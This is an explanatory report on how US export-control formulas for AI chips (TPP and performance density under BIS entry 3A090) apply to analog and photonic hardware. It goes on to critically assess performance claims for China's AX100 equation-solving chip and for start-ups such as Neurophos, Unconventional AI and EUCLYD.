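These are readings of the text, not rulings by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and administers the rules. If these readings are right, the entry covers some research chips that pose little risk and could miss a powerful photonic accelerator.

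### The analog rule of 2022

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, explicitly addressed analog hardware. At the time, Entry 3A090 covered a chip if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips and scored 4,800 or more for processing performance. For digital circuits, the score was trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Analog and multi-level circuits have no obvious bit length, so the rule used eight instead. Its examples of computing units included spiking and photonic units.

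This provision lasted about a year. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced the whole definition, effective November 2023. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS dropped the test of how fast chips exchange data and added a test of performance per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from getting round the rule by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

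That purpose doesn't explain why BIS dropped the separate provision for analog circuits. BIS may have wanted one formula for every chip, or may have thought that no analog chip would come near the threshold soon. If it thought the latter, it was right about the products then on sale. Mythic's M1 performs 25 trillion operations per second, so even with the multiplier of eight it would have scored only 200.

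### What the current formula counts

Entry 3A090.a now covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" that pass a performance test. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times b,$$

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and $b$ is the bit length of the operation. The 2 converts multiply-accumulates into operations. If the two numbers being multiplied have different lengths, $b$ is the longer one.

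A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (explained below) is at least 5.92. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from both tiers if they have a TPP below 4,800.

A digital chip that performs 600 trillion eight-bit operations per second, or 300 trillion multiply-accumulates, has a TPP of 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. The entry covers chips with a TPP of "4800 or more", so this chip is controlled. At 599 trillion operations per second, it would be just below the main threshold, though it might still be controlled under the density test.

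The start-up Neurophos claims that its planned photonic chip will perform 470,000 trillion four-bit operations per second. If the optical core's operations count toward TPP, the chip's TPP is 470,000 × 4 = 1.88 million, almost 400 times the threshold. The 2022 formula would have given twice as much because it treated every analog operation as eight bits long.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP |
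|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1, if its analog arrays count | 25 | 8 | 200 |
| Google's first TPU | 92 | 8 | 736 |
| Digital chip exactly at the threshold | 600 | 8 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 2,000 | 8 | about 16,000 |
| Claimed photonic chip, if its optical core counts | 470,000 | 4 | 1,880,000 |

The formula uses a chip's theoretical peak speed, which BIS assumes is the highest figure in the manufacturer's brochure. A start-up that exaggerates its chip's speed to impress investors could therefore make the chip harder to export.

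TPP does not account for energy use. A chip that does the same arithmetic with a thousandth of the power gets the same score, and a slow but very efficient chip gets a low one. Skipping calculations doesn't raise the score either, because the formula counts operations as if the chip processed every number in the network. Spiking chips gain most of their advantage by skipping calculations, but they are so far below the threshold that this omission hardly matters yet. At its upper limit of just under 60 billion synaptic operations per second, TrueNorth would score about 1 if each operation counted as an eight-bit multiply-accumulate.

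### How older factories affect performance density

Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, the raised type that manufacturers generally adopted at around the 16- and 14-nanometre generations to replace the flat transistors on older chips.

If every die has flat transistors, the density test has no area to divide by and presumably doesn't apply. Such a chip could score 4,700 without needing a licence under 3A090, however small it was. A thousand of them would have the combined TPP of about 290 H100s. The density test was meant to prevent this sort of workaround, but only a chip that can reach a high score on a mature process could use it. Google's first TPU, a 28-nanometre chip, scored 736, so BIS had little reason to worry about digital chips of that generation. It would have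 more reason to worry about an analog chip that really delivered a large gain on the same process.

The rule has the opposite effect on a product that combines old and new dies, because it counts only the area of the advanced silicon. Suppose a product has a TPP of 2,000, with 100 square millimetres of advanced digital silicon and 400 of older analog silicon. Dividing by the total area would give a density of 4, which belongs in the lower tier. The rule instead gives a density of 20, so a data-centre product would fall under 3A090.a. Mythic's planned Vanguard is a mixed design, with a 28-nanometre analog die and a 5-nanometre digital one, and its classification depends largely on whether the analog die's operations count towards its TPP.

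### Whether an analog core counts

On a plain reading, 3A090 doesn't cover a chip with no digital processing unit. This exception may apply to almost no chips, since practical analog and photonic chips, including Mythic's, have digital circuits around their cores. But the entry doesn't define "digital processing unit", so a maker could argue that circuits which only convert signals or pass data along don't count as one.

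For a chip with a digital processor, the text can be read in two ways. Under the narrower reading, only the digital units' performance counts toward the threshold, not the analog core's. The grammar favours this reading, because the entry refers to digital units "having" the required performance. The rule's history also favours it, because BIS explicitly included analog units in 2022 and then removed that wording.

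On the broad reading, one digital processing unit is enough to bring a chip into the entry, and every processing unit on it then counts toward TPP. The definition of TPP supports this reading because it includes "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital". TPP is also a total for the whole chip, so it can't sensibly belong to one unit, which weakens the grammatical argument for the narrow reading.

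The rest of the text doesn't settle the question. A note to the entry lists "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" among the controlled circuits, but both can be entirely digital, as NorthPole is. Entry 4A090 covers analog computers, but only those containing a chip that meets the limits in 3A090, which raises the same question.

Bit length is also a problem, because a voltage or a beam of light has no bits. A regulator could instead use the bit length of the number that a converter turned into that voltage or beam. For the photonic chip above, the maker's description of its operations as four-bit would probably be enough.

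The broad reading seems slightly better for a chip whose analog and digital parts work together on the same multiplications, but a court or BIS could reasonably choose the narrow one. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS to classify the product, and most would have good reason to, because selling a chip with a high TPP on the basis of one missing adjective would be a serious legal risk. A company that wanted to sell to China might still prefer to rely on the narrow reading for as long as BIS allowed it.

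### Other rules that depend on the same score

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has built several later rules on this classification. One of them, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), applies to chip factories and packaging companies. If they export a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that it is a 3A090.a data-centre chip. They can overcome this presumption, for instance, with a statement of the chip's TPP from an approved designer or, in specified circumstances, by showing that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

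This approach partly avoids the argument about analog arithmetic because it starts from how the factory made the chip. But it does not cover a chip with flat transistors made on a 28- or 40-nanometre process.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on licences for China. It had presumed that it would refuse them, but it now considers applications case by case for certain commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM, the ordinary kind of computer memory, includes high-bandwidth memory but not the faster SRAM in Groq's chips, so the bandwidth limit would hardly restrict them. This shows more clearly than the analog question that a limit written for GPUs can fit another design badly.

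The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with foreign customers who use chips without importing them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), covered chips now need a licence if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Linked data centres count as one. A data centre that later changes its use may also need permission, even for chips already installed.

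The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s. Seven of the claimed photonic chips would exceed that total if their optical cores counted. But the rule covers only chips that already fall under 3A090 or its linked entries, so a data centre of chips outside those entries could serve Chinese customers without a licence under this rule.

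The November rule also made it harder for factories to overcome the presumption when a chip's designer comes from certain countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of designers based in Israel, who cannot qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has approved them individually. National Law Review's summary mentions no changes to the formulas for TPP or performance density.

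### How laws on training compute count operations

Laws that apply to AI developers count the total operations used to train a model, not the number a chip can perform per second. The EU's AI Act counts floating-point operations, which it defines as mathematical operations on floating-point numbers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations", so it also covers training with whole numbers. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 used the broader term "computational operations", with integer and floating-point operations as examples. None of these definitions mentions analog hardware or adjusts for bit length, so a four-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one.

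Guidelines from the European Commission describe two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \times t \times p \times u,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $t$ the training time, $p$ each chip's peak speed and $u$ the share of that speed it actually achieves. If 10,000 chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second run at 40% of it for 35 days, the total is about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, slightly above the EU threshold.

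The other way starts from the model. In a standard language model, each weight takes part in roughly one multiply-accumulate for every token of training text, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with $W$ weights and $D$ training tokens therefore needs about

$$C = 6WD$$

operations. For 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, this again gives $1.2 \times 10^{25}$.

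The second method depends on the model, not the chip, so it also works for analog chips if they train the same kind of model in the usual way. A developer could still object that multiplying a voltage by a conductance isn't a floating-point operation. That would be a weak defence in the EU, where the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, but the wording matters more in California. For now the issue is mostly theoretical, because chips like Mythic's cannot train large models.

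### How fast a definition can change

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can close a gap in its definitions quickly. It released the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). When the January 2025 rule on chip factories needed a correction to entry 3A090, BIS published one within a month. BIS could clearly cover analog and photonic cores by restoring a version of the 2022 wording. It could count flat-transistor dies in the density test with another short amendment, although that might also affect many ordinary chips.

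Political decisions about amending export rules often take longer than drafting the amendments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme from the end of the Biden administration, but did not formally rescind it until 18 months later. Companies can also buy many chips before an amendment takes effect.

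A prompt amendment to the rules can require a licence from an American designer, or from a foreign factory that depends on American technology, but it cannot stop a country from making chips in its own older factories. If China makes an analog chip with its own equipment and uses it at home, there is no export for the United States to license.

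## China's AX100 analog chip

In November 2026 the Chinese company Anatrix announced the AX100, an analog chip that it says China can make on its own with older manufacturing technology. The design comes from research at Peking University. Unlike Mythic's chips, which multiply, the AX100 solves equations.

### How a circuit solves equations

An analog multiplier starts with known voltages and measures the currents they produce. Sun, Pedretti and colleagues (2019), in *Solving matrix equations in one step with cross-point resistive arrays*, described a circuit that works in the other direction and finds the voltages that would produce a given set of currents. This amounts to solving a set of equations, written $Ax = b$, where the matrix $A$ and the results $b$ are known and $x$ is not. It takes five steps:

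1. Someone stores the entries of $A$ in an array as conductances. The cells are resistive memory, which keeps the resistance that a strong voltage pulse has given it.
2. The circuit feeds the numbers in $b$ into the array as currents, one on each wire.
3. An amplifier on each wire compares the incoming current with the current that the cells draw, and changes one of the voltages to reduce the difference.
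4. Every voltage affects every wire, so all the amplifiers keep adjusting until the currents balance.
5. Converters read the final voltages, which are $x$.

In the earlier example of a flash array, voltages of 0.2 and 0.1 produced currents of 4.5 and 5 nanoamps. If a solver with the same conductances receives those currents, its voltages settle at 0.2 and 0.1, but only if the amplifiers' corrections reduce the overall error. If the two amplifiers in this example were swapped, the voltages would move further and further from those values. Wireless networks often need to solve equations whose matrices describe how strongly different signals overlap, and the voltages do settle for those matrices.

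Small errors can do more damage in solving equations than in multiplying. Suppose $x + y = 2$ and $x + 1.01y = 2.01$, so $x$ and $y$ are both 1. If a cell drifts and turns 1.01 into 1.02, an error of 1%, the circuit gives $y = 0.5$.

Sun's team, now at Peking University, deals with this by correcting the answer repeatedly. The system precisely multiplies $A$ by the rough answer and subtracts the result from $b$. It then uses the same imprecise array to solve for the correction that would make up the difference, and adds that correction to the answer. In the example, the first two corrections raise $y$ from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875, halving the error each time.

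To multiply precisely, the team uses bit slicing, which splits each number across several cells. If one cell reliably holds three bits, a 24-bit number needs eight cells. A high-precision solver therefore still does a lot of multiplication, with signal conversion in every round. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), a review of the field, describes the converter overhead as manageable with careful design.

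### What the Peking University team built

Sun's team published its high-precision solver in *Nature Electronics* in October 2025. The state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily covered it in an article by 张 (2025), *首次!突破世纪难题!我国成功研制出新型芯片*. The newspaper's figures and the team's wording show that the best-known claim is about a larger problem than the one in the main experiment.

| Matrix | Result | Basis |
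|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 24-bit precision, with an error of around $10^{-7}$ after ten rounds | Experiment |
| 32 by 32 | Faster than a single core of a high-end GPU | The team says its device has already done this |
| 128 by 128 | Over 1,000 times the throughput of a top digital processor, with over 100 times the energy efficiency | Projection |

*China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025), an article on Peking University's website, says the chip could reach that speed "with future improvements". Some news outlets dropped this condition. For example, the full headline of Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* says the chip "is 1,000 times faster" than high-end Nvidia GPUs.

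The 32-by-32 comparison is real progress for analog computing, but a GPU is easy to match on a problem that small. An H100 has many thousands of small cores, so programmers use it to solve many small matrix problems at once.

The team's next chip had a smaller speed advantage, but on a more practical task. According to Soha's *Trung Quốc phát triển chip analogue nhanh gấp 1.000 lần*, it trained recommendation systems 12 times as fast as advanced digital processors and with more than 200 times the energy efficiency, using data comparable in size to Netflix's and Yahoo's.

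Larger matrices are hard to build. *BlockAMC* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from Sun's laboratory, attributes this to manufacturing yield and imperfect devices. It proposes splitting a large matrix into blocks and working through them in sequence. This makes bigger problems possible, but the solution then takes more than one step.

### What Anatrix has reported

The fullest account of the AX100 is IT之家's *世界首颗：单次矩阵方程求解时间小于 100 纳秒，国产新型模拟计算芯片问世*, which relays a report in Science and Technology Daily. Anatrix completed the chip's tape-out, its first trial production, in October 2026. In the company's tests, the chip solved a matrix equation in less than 100 nanoseconds and used about 80 milliwatts. Neither this article nor a shorter one in English in Global Times mentions a test by anyone outside the company.

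Anatrix calls the AX100 the world's first fully integrated chip to solve matrix equations in one step. That is doubtful, because *A fully integrated analogue closed-loop in-memory computing accelerator* (Mannocci, Pedretti and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that also solves equations by analog feedback and has its amplifiers and converters on board. Sun is a co-author. Their chip has two 64-by-64 arrays, uses ordinary SRAM instead of resistive memory, and was made with a 90-nanometre process, so it supports the claim that a useful solver can be made without an advanced factory.

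IT之家's report does not give the size of the matrix that the AX100 solved in 100 nanoseconds, and the result means little without that size. Gaussian elimination, a standard digital method, takes about $(2/3)n^3$ operations for a matrix with $n$ rows and columns. The table shows how fast a digital chip would have to work to match the AX100 at four possible matrix sizes.

| Matrix | Operations needed | Trillion operations per second | The same, per watt |
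|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 2,700 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 64 by 64 | 175,000 | 1.7 | 22 |
| 128 by 128 | 1.4 million | 14 | 175 |
| 512 by 512 | 89 million | 895 | 11,000 |

An H100 peaks at about 3 trillion eight-bit operations per second per watt. The AX100 would be less efficient at 16 by 16, but around 60 times as efficient at 128 by 128. This comparison somewhat understates the AX100's relative efficiency, since a GPU runs far below its peak when it solves small sets of equations.

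The report does give a problem size for the digital chip, which it says needs about 500 million multiply-adds, and tens of microseconds or more, to solve a 512-by-512 problem. Gaussian elimination takes 89 million operations, or about 45 million multiply-adds, so the report's figure looks 11 times too high. It would be about right for computing the complete inverse of a matrix of complex numbers, which wireless engineers use, but solving one set of equations doesn't require the inverse. Readers may also wrongly assume that the AX100's 100 nanoseconds refer to a 512-by-512 problem.

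A precision figure is missing too. Anatrix's chief executive, Xiang Rui, says the chip reads out its answer only once. But the Peking University team needed ten rounds to reach an error of $10^{-7}$, and IT之家 puts the precision of earlier analog computing at around one part in a hundred. So the 100-nanosecond answer is probably rough, and ten rounds would take at least ten times as long, unless the AX100 works differently.

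The time needed to load a new matrix may matter even more. If loading takes $t_w$, solving takes $t_s$, and the chip uses each matrix $k$ times, the average time per solution is

$$t_s + \frac{t_w}{k}.$$

If loading a matrix took 10 microseconds, for example, a chip that used each matrix once would take 10.1 microseconds per solution, about 100 times the advertised 0.1 microseconds. If it used each matrix 1,000 times, the average would fall to 0.11 microseconds.

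Anatrix claims smaller gains than the university team projected a year earlier. For a 128-by-128 wireless task, the company reports 20 to 207 times the throughput of existing digital chips and GPUs, and 28 to 61 times the energy efficiency. The team had projected more than 1,000 times the throughput and more than 100 times the energy efficiency. The two comparisons may use different digital chips, but Mythic's claimed lead also shrank as its first product approached. A 20-fold gain in throughput would still be very useful in a mobile base station.

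### Where equation solving could enter AI training

According to the Chinese news site 网易新闻, Sun describes multiplication as the core of AI inference, while solving equations, which the AX100 is built to do, is the core of second-order training.

Ordinary training calculates a gradient $g$, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, and moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error. A second-order method also takes into account how the gradient itself changes from place to place, which is recorded in a matrix $H$. It solves

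$$Hd = g$$

and moves the weights along $d$ instead. The calculation for each step is more complicated, but training may need fewer steps.

Anatrix tested this on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and restore it, and a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The autoencoder had 2.93 million weights and the transformer 2.72 million. The company reports that the resources needed to update the weights fell by 92% for the autoencoder, a factor of 12.5, but by only 56% for the transformer, a factor of 2.3.

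The company has not named the baseline for these figures. IT之家 credits the savings to the second-order method, not specifically to the chip. If the comparison was with ordinary training, some of the savings may come from the method needing fewer steps, which would also be true on a GPU. A fair test would run the same second-order method on the AX100 and on a GPU until both models were equally good.

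The models were also tiny, and their size probably makes the chip look better than it would in frontier training. Even for the transformer, the full matrix $H$ would have more than 7 trillion entries, so practical methods use approximations. A common one handles each layer separately. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, it replaces $H$ with two $n$-by-$n$ matrices, and solving with both takes about $(16/3)n^3$ operations. Ordinary training of that layer on a batch of $D$ tokens takes about $6n^2D$. Solving therefore adds a share of

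$$\frac{(16/3)n^3}{6n^2D} = \frac{8n}{9D}.$$

For a small layer with $n = 512$ and a batch of 1,000 tokens, this is 46%, so a faster solver could help a lot. For a large layer with $n = 8{,}192$ and a batch of 4 million tokens, it is about 0.2%. Even if a GPU were ten times as slow at solving as at multiplying, the AX100 could save at most about 2% of the training time. If second-order methods turn out to be very good for large models, developers could use them on the GPUs they already have.

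*Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) shows that resistive arrays can multiply as well as solve, depending on the circuit around them. A design that used the same arrays to multiply would be useful for language models, but it would have to overcome the same noise and conversion overhead as Mythic's. The roadmap also notes that engineers can replace one type of resistive memory with another, so restricting the supply of one material would do little to stop such a chip.

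### Other Chinese chips made without advanced lithography

Xiang told Science and Technology Daily that the AX100 could help China overtake its rivals by taking a different approach, and the company stresses that China can control every stage of production. Chinese laboratories and state media have made similar claims about several other chips.

An article republished by Tsinghua University says the university's photonic chip reached 4.6 million billion operations per second in a laboratory test, 3,000 times the speed of Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made it with 20-year-old technology. The article notes that US sanctions cover the A100 and that China has no access to the machines used to make such chips.

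The 3,000-fold figure can be right only if the A100 was running at about 0.5% of its rated peak. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the Tsinghua chip was only about 15 times as fast as that. The task was classifying images, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *Chinese scientists develop super-efficient all-analog photoelectronic chip* (2023) describes the chip as a prototype.

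In a narrower result from brain research, Peking University reports that a 40-nanometre chip with resistive memory reconstructed the surface of the cortex from images up to 478 times as fast as an A100. When calculating neural activity, the chip was only 4 to 36 times as fast as the best digital chips designed for the job.

A digital chip announced in July 2026 looks more important for AI than any of these. 盛's *每秒520萬億次浮點運算 中國自研AI晶片取得架構突破*, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that the chip performs 520 trillion floating-point operations per second and is made with a 14-nanometre process, which does not require EUV machines. If those are 16-bit operations, it is about half as fast as an H100. Its designers stacked the memory on top of the processor and report a bandwidth of 6.4 terabytes per second, 80% of the B200's. The chip works with mainstream AI software, and its makers offer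 it in large clusters for both training and inference.

These figures also need independent testing, but if they are roughly right, China has a more direct way around the restrictions on advanced manufacturing than analog computing. This chip does the arithmetic that language models need, and developers would not have to change their training methods to use it.

### Why a state might back a chip that companies would not buy

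A government that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips would compare a new design with what it can get, which may be a weaker licensed chip, a smuggled one or a domestic one. Suppose a new chip does a third as much work per dollar as an H100. A company that can buy H100s has no use for it, but it is a good choice for a laboratory whose only alternative does a fifth as much. A government may also pay extra for a supply that no other country can cut off.

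China has already built a very large supercomputer from unusual domestic hardware. 广东省高性能计算学会's *重磅登顶全球 TOP500！学会副理事长卢宇彤教授领衔“灵晟”超算刷新世界算力纪录* (2026) reports that LineShine, which uses Chinese-designed CPUs and no GPUs, ranked first in June 2026 among the world's fastest supercomputers. Public institutes are also working on software, a weakness of most earlier challengers. The Institute of Computing Technology's *Storage and Computing Integrated Chip EDA Toolchain* (2025) describes open-source tools that automatically fit neural networks to in-memory computing chips.

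So a chip's failure in the market is weaker evidence that it would be useless to China. If 95% of the chips that are useless to a sanctioned state fail commercially, and 70% of the useful ones do too, then learning that a chip has failed lowers the odds that it is useful by only about a quarter. For example, Mythic's shortage of cash in 2022 is weak evidence of what a government could do with flash arrays.

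Even with public money, the cells will still drift, and solving equations will still be a very small part of training a large model. TrueNorth and Loihi, whose backers also did not need quick sales, are better comparisons than Mythic, and neither became suitable for large language models.

A government also has a limited number of chip engineers, and those working on an analog solver cannot also work on a 14-nanometre digital accelerator. If China's main aim is to train frontier models, the accelerator seems a much better use of their time. Because a state can keep a project going without customers, continued funding is not good evidence that the chip works.

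China could still have good reasons to support the AX100. Anatrix reports that the chip makes robots' motion planning and mapping several times faster, and Mannocci and colleagues used their similar chip to track a rocket's path. These uses matter to industry and armed forces. An analog solver is far better suited to them than to training a language model, because they require solving small sets of equations quickly with little power.

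## Three current start-up claims: Unconventional AI, Neurophos and EUCLYD

Anatrix may get state support whether or not its chip sells. Unconventional AI and Neurophos in the United States and EUCLYD in the Netherlands have to satisfy private investors, and they claim gains of 10-fold to 1,000-fold. So far, Unconventional AI has shown a software simulation, Neurophos has published the specification of a chip it plans to make, and EUCLYD has a working first chip.

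### Unconventional AI and its simulated oscillators

Naveen Rao, who used to lead AI at the software company Databricks, founded Unconventional AI with several academics. They include Michael Carbin of MIT and Sara Achour of Stanford, according to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*. SiliconANGLE reports that the company has raised $475 million. Unconventional AI released its first model, Un-0, in June 2026.

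Un-0 generates images with coupled oscillators. An oscillator here is a small circuit whose output keeps switching between a high and a low voltage. Engineers can build one by joining an odd number of inverters in a ring. Each inverter turns high into low and low into high, so the signal never settles. The oscillator's position in its cycle, called its phase, can represent a number. Connected oscillators speed one another up or slow one another down, and the Kuramoto model describes how:

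$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \sum_j K_{ij} \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the phase of oscillator $i$, $\omega_i$ is its natural frequency, and $K_{ij}$ is how strongly oscillator $j$ pulls on it. Take two oscillators with the same frequency, one a quarter of a cycle ahead. If both couplings are positive, the leader slows down and the other speeds up until they are in step. If both are negative, the gap grows to half a cycle. Thousands of oscillators with different couplings can form much more complicated patterns.

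To make a picture, Un-0 starts with random phases and lets them evolve. The final phases are a compressed form of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels, according to *Un-0*, Unconventional AI's description of the model. During training, the company adjusted the couplings and natural frequencies.

The energy saving would come from using physical interactions between oscillators in place of digital calculation. A digital computer that simulates 4,096 fully connected oscillators must calculate nearly 17 million sine terms for each small time step.

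Live Science describes Un-0 as using physical oscillators, but The Next Web points out that it runs on a software simulation of hardware that did not yet exist. So the 1,000-fold saving is a forecast, made against the vague baseline of "conventional computing" in general.

The simulation does provide evidence about image quality that other researchers can check. *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) compares Un-0 with other simulated oscillators on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. The newer oscillators matched Un-0 with 1,024 oscillators and outperformed it by a growing margin with 2,048 and 4,096. They also don't need different natural frequencies, which should make them easier to build. Researchers had mostly tested earlier image generators for unusual hardware on handwritten digits, so both models are an advance.

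The released versions of Un-0 are still far from a commercial image generator. According to The Next Web, the company says Un-0's results are comparable to those of models like Stable Diffusion, but these versions produce images of only 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels. A 512 by 512 image, a common size for Stable Diffusion, has 64 times as many pixels as the larger of these. The company concedes on its blog, quoted by Live Science, that conventional generators still produce better images and use their parameters more efficiently.

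### How much energy oscillators might save

*Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (Wang, 2026), which Achour co-wrote, gives a better idea of the possible saving. It estimates that an oscillator chip would use 23 microjoules to generate a small image of a handwritten digit, compared with 7,000 to 79,000 microjoules for digital models. That is 300 to 3,400 times less energy, so a factor of 1,000 is not absurd.

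The saving depends heavily on the wiring. Wang and Achour extrapolated from a real 28-nanometre chip with 1,440 oscillators. Their design has 3,136, each with 24 connections and four-bit coupling strengths. Connecting every oscillator to every other would raise the energy to about 2,500 microjoules per image and reduce the saving to between 3 and 32 times. Connections also take up space. Of two 65-nanometre chips with the same area, one that connected only neighbouring oscillators had 560 of them, and a fully connected one had 30.

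By the same formula, a chip with 16,384 oscillators, as many as the largest Un-0 model simulates, would draw about 12 watts with 24 connections per oscillator and 6,800 watts with every possible connection. Wang and Achour got poor images from plain Kuramoto dynamics and much better ones after adding a reference signal that stabilises the phases. Un-0 uses Kuramoto dynamics and produces decent photographs, perhaps because its oscillators have more connections or because its decoder accounts for much of the image quality. The extra connections and the decoder would both use energy. If the decoder runs on digital circuits and uses just 1% of the energy a conventional generator does, a 1,000-fold saving on the other 99% would give a 91-fold saving overall.

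Noise could also be a problem. In the Stanford simulations, a little noise hardly affected the images, but four times as much made them clearly worse.

Oscillator chips already exist for other purposes. COBI, a working chip described in the University of Minnesota's *Coupled-oscillator-based Ising chip COBI proves significantly superior in key benchmarking tests*, solves optimisation problems. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) uses the Ising model, a physics model of interacting magnets, to explain how such networks can perform optimisation, act as memory and carry out some AI operations. Oscillators can therefore compute, but Unconventional AI still has to build an oscillator chip that generates good images at the promised energy.

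### Neurophos and its optical core

Neurophos, based in Austin, Texas, is developing a photonic processor called the Tulkas T100. TechRadar reports a projected speed of 470,000 trillion four-bit operations per second at 1 to 2 kilowatts. The Register writes that this is "in theory" about ten times the speed of Nvidia's new Rubin GPU at roughly the same power. Production is due around 2028. If mainstream chips double in efficiency every two years, a product that arrives two years after that comparison would have only a fivefold lead.

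Neurophos, which has raised $110 million, claims its optical elements are 10,000 times smaller than conventional ones, so many more fit on a chip. They form a metasurface, a flat layer of tiny structures that changes the light falling on it, and the chip can tune them electronically. Reflectors fold the light's path so that it enters and leaves on the same side, which lets the optical layer sit on top of an ordinary chip, as XPU.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* explains. The company has withheld details of the metasurface, so outsiders can't judge how precisely it sets a weight.

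The headline speed looks like a theoretical peak, with every element of four cores busy on every clock cycle. The optical core is a grid of about 1,000 by 1,000 elements and runs at 56 billion cycles per second. If the grid is exactly 1,024 by 1,024, one core can perform 117,000 trillion operations per second, and four cores can perform almost exactly the headline 470,000 trillion. TechSpot also calls the numbers theoretical.

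Supplying the cores with data and reading their results may use more energy than the light does. On each tick, a core of this size takes in 1,024 numbers and produces 1,024 results, and electronics have to convert all of them. Four cores would produce about 230 trillion results per second, so every picojoule spent on reading a result adds 230 watts. The inputs alone would take about 115 terabytes per second, about 14 times what the B200's high-bandwidth memory delivers. TechSpot reports that the engineers therefore surrounded the core with SRAM and vector units, which are digital circuits that process many numbers at once.

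### Why the T100 still needs controlled memory

Each T100 would also have 768 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory for the model's weights. If this memory is as fast as the B200's, it could deliver 16 trillion four-bit weights per second, and the chip would have to use each weight nearly 15,000 times to reach its peak speed. That is possible when the chip processes a long prompt, which Neurophos expects to be an early use, because the same weights are applied to thousands of tokens. When the chip generates an answer for a single user, the memory would limit its speed, as it does a GPU's.

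A country that copied the optical core would therefore still need a lot of memory of a kind that has been under US export controls since December 2024. Google's TPU 8t has 216 gigabytes per chip, according to the supercomputing specialist Lockwood, less than a third as much as the T100. The country would also need a factory for the fast digital circuits under the optics.

Ordinary memory is an alternative. Jon Peddie Research reports that the German company Q.ANT uses ordinary memory, managed by a host computer, for its photonic processor. But a T100 with slower memory would spend more time waiting for data. Q.ANT also sells its processor as an addition to GPUs rather than a replacement. In November 2026 it ran a language model on its newest processor and an AMD GPU together, and it plans commercial systems for the second half of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Фотонные сопроцессоры Q.ANT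 NPU Gen 2+ ускорят работу ИИ*.

### What Lightmatter did instead

Lightmatter, a US company founded in 2017, also set out to sell photonic processors. It has since moved towards optical links, which carry data between conventional chips.

Links are an easier product because the light only has to deliver ones and zeros correctly, not finely graded numbers, and customers can keep their GPUs and software. Lightmatter has continued its research on processors, and in April 2025 it described one in *Nature* that ran unmodified transformers and ResNet, an image-recognition network, as Jon Peddie Research notes. That is an improvement on Mythic, whose customers had to retrain their networks, but Lightmatter's processor was not for sale. The links make large clusters of mainstream accelerators work better, which if anything gives governments more reason to control those accelerators.

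### What EUCLYD measured

Bernardo Kastrup and Atul Sinha founded EUCLYD in Eindhoven in 2024. Its chip is digital and programmable, and its results come from working hardware. Ten weeks after the first chips arrived from Samsung, a complete language model was running on several of them in the laboratory, according to Engineers Online's *Euclyd krijgt eerste programmeerbare AI-processor binnen tien weken aan de praat* (2026).

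EUCLYD reports 4.1 picojoules per multiply-accumulate on Samsung's 8-nanometre process. *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, opens by saying that the chip demonstrated a 100-fold improvement in energy efficiency. Further down, the article gives the factor of 100 as the company's estimate for a future rack with 32 much larger chip packages, so the first chip did not demonstrate it.

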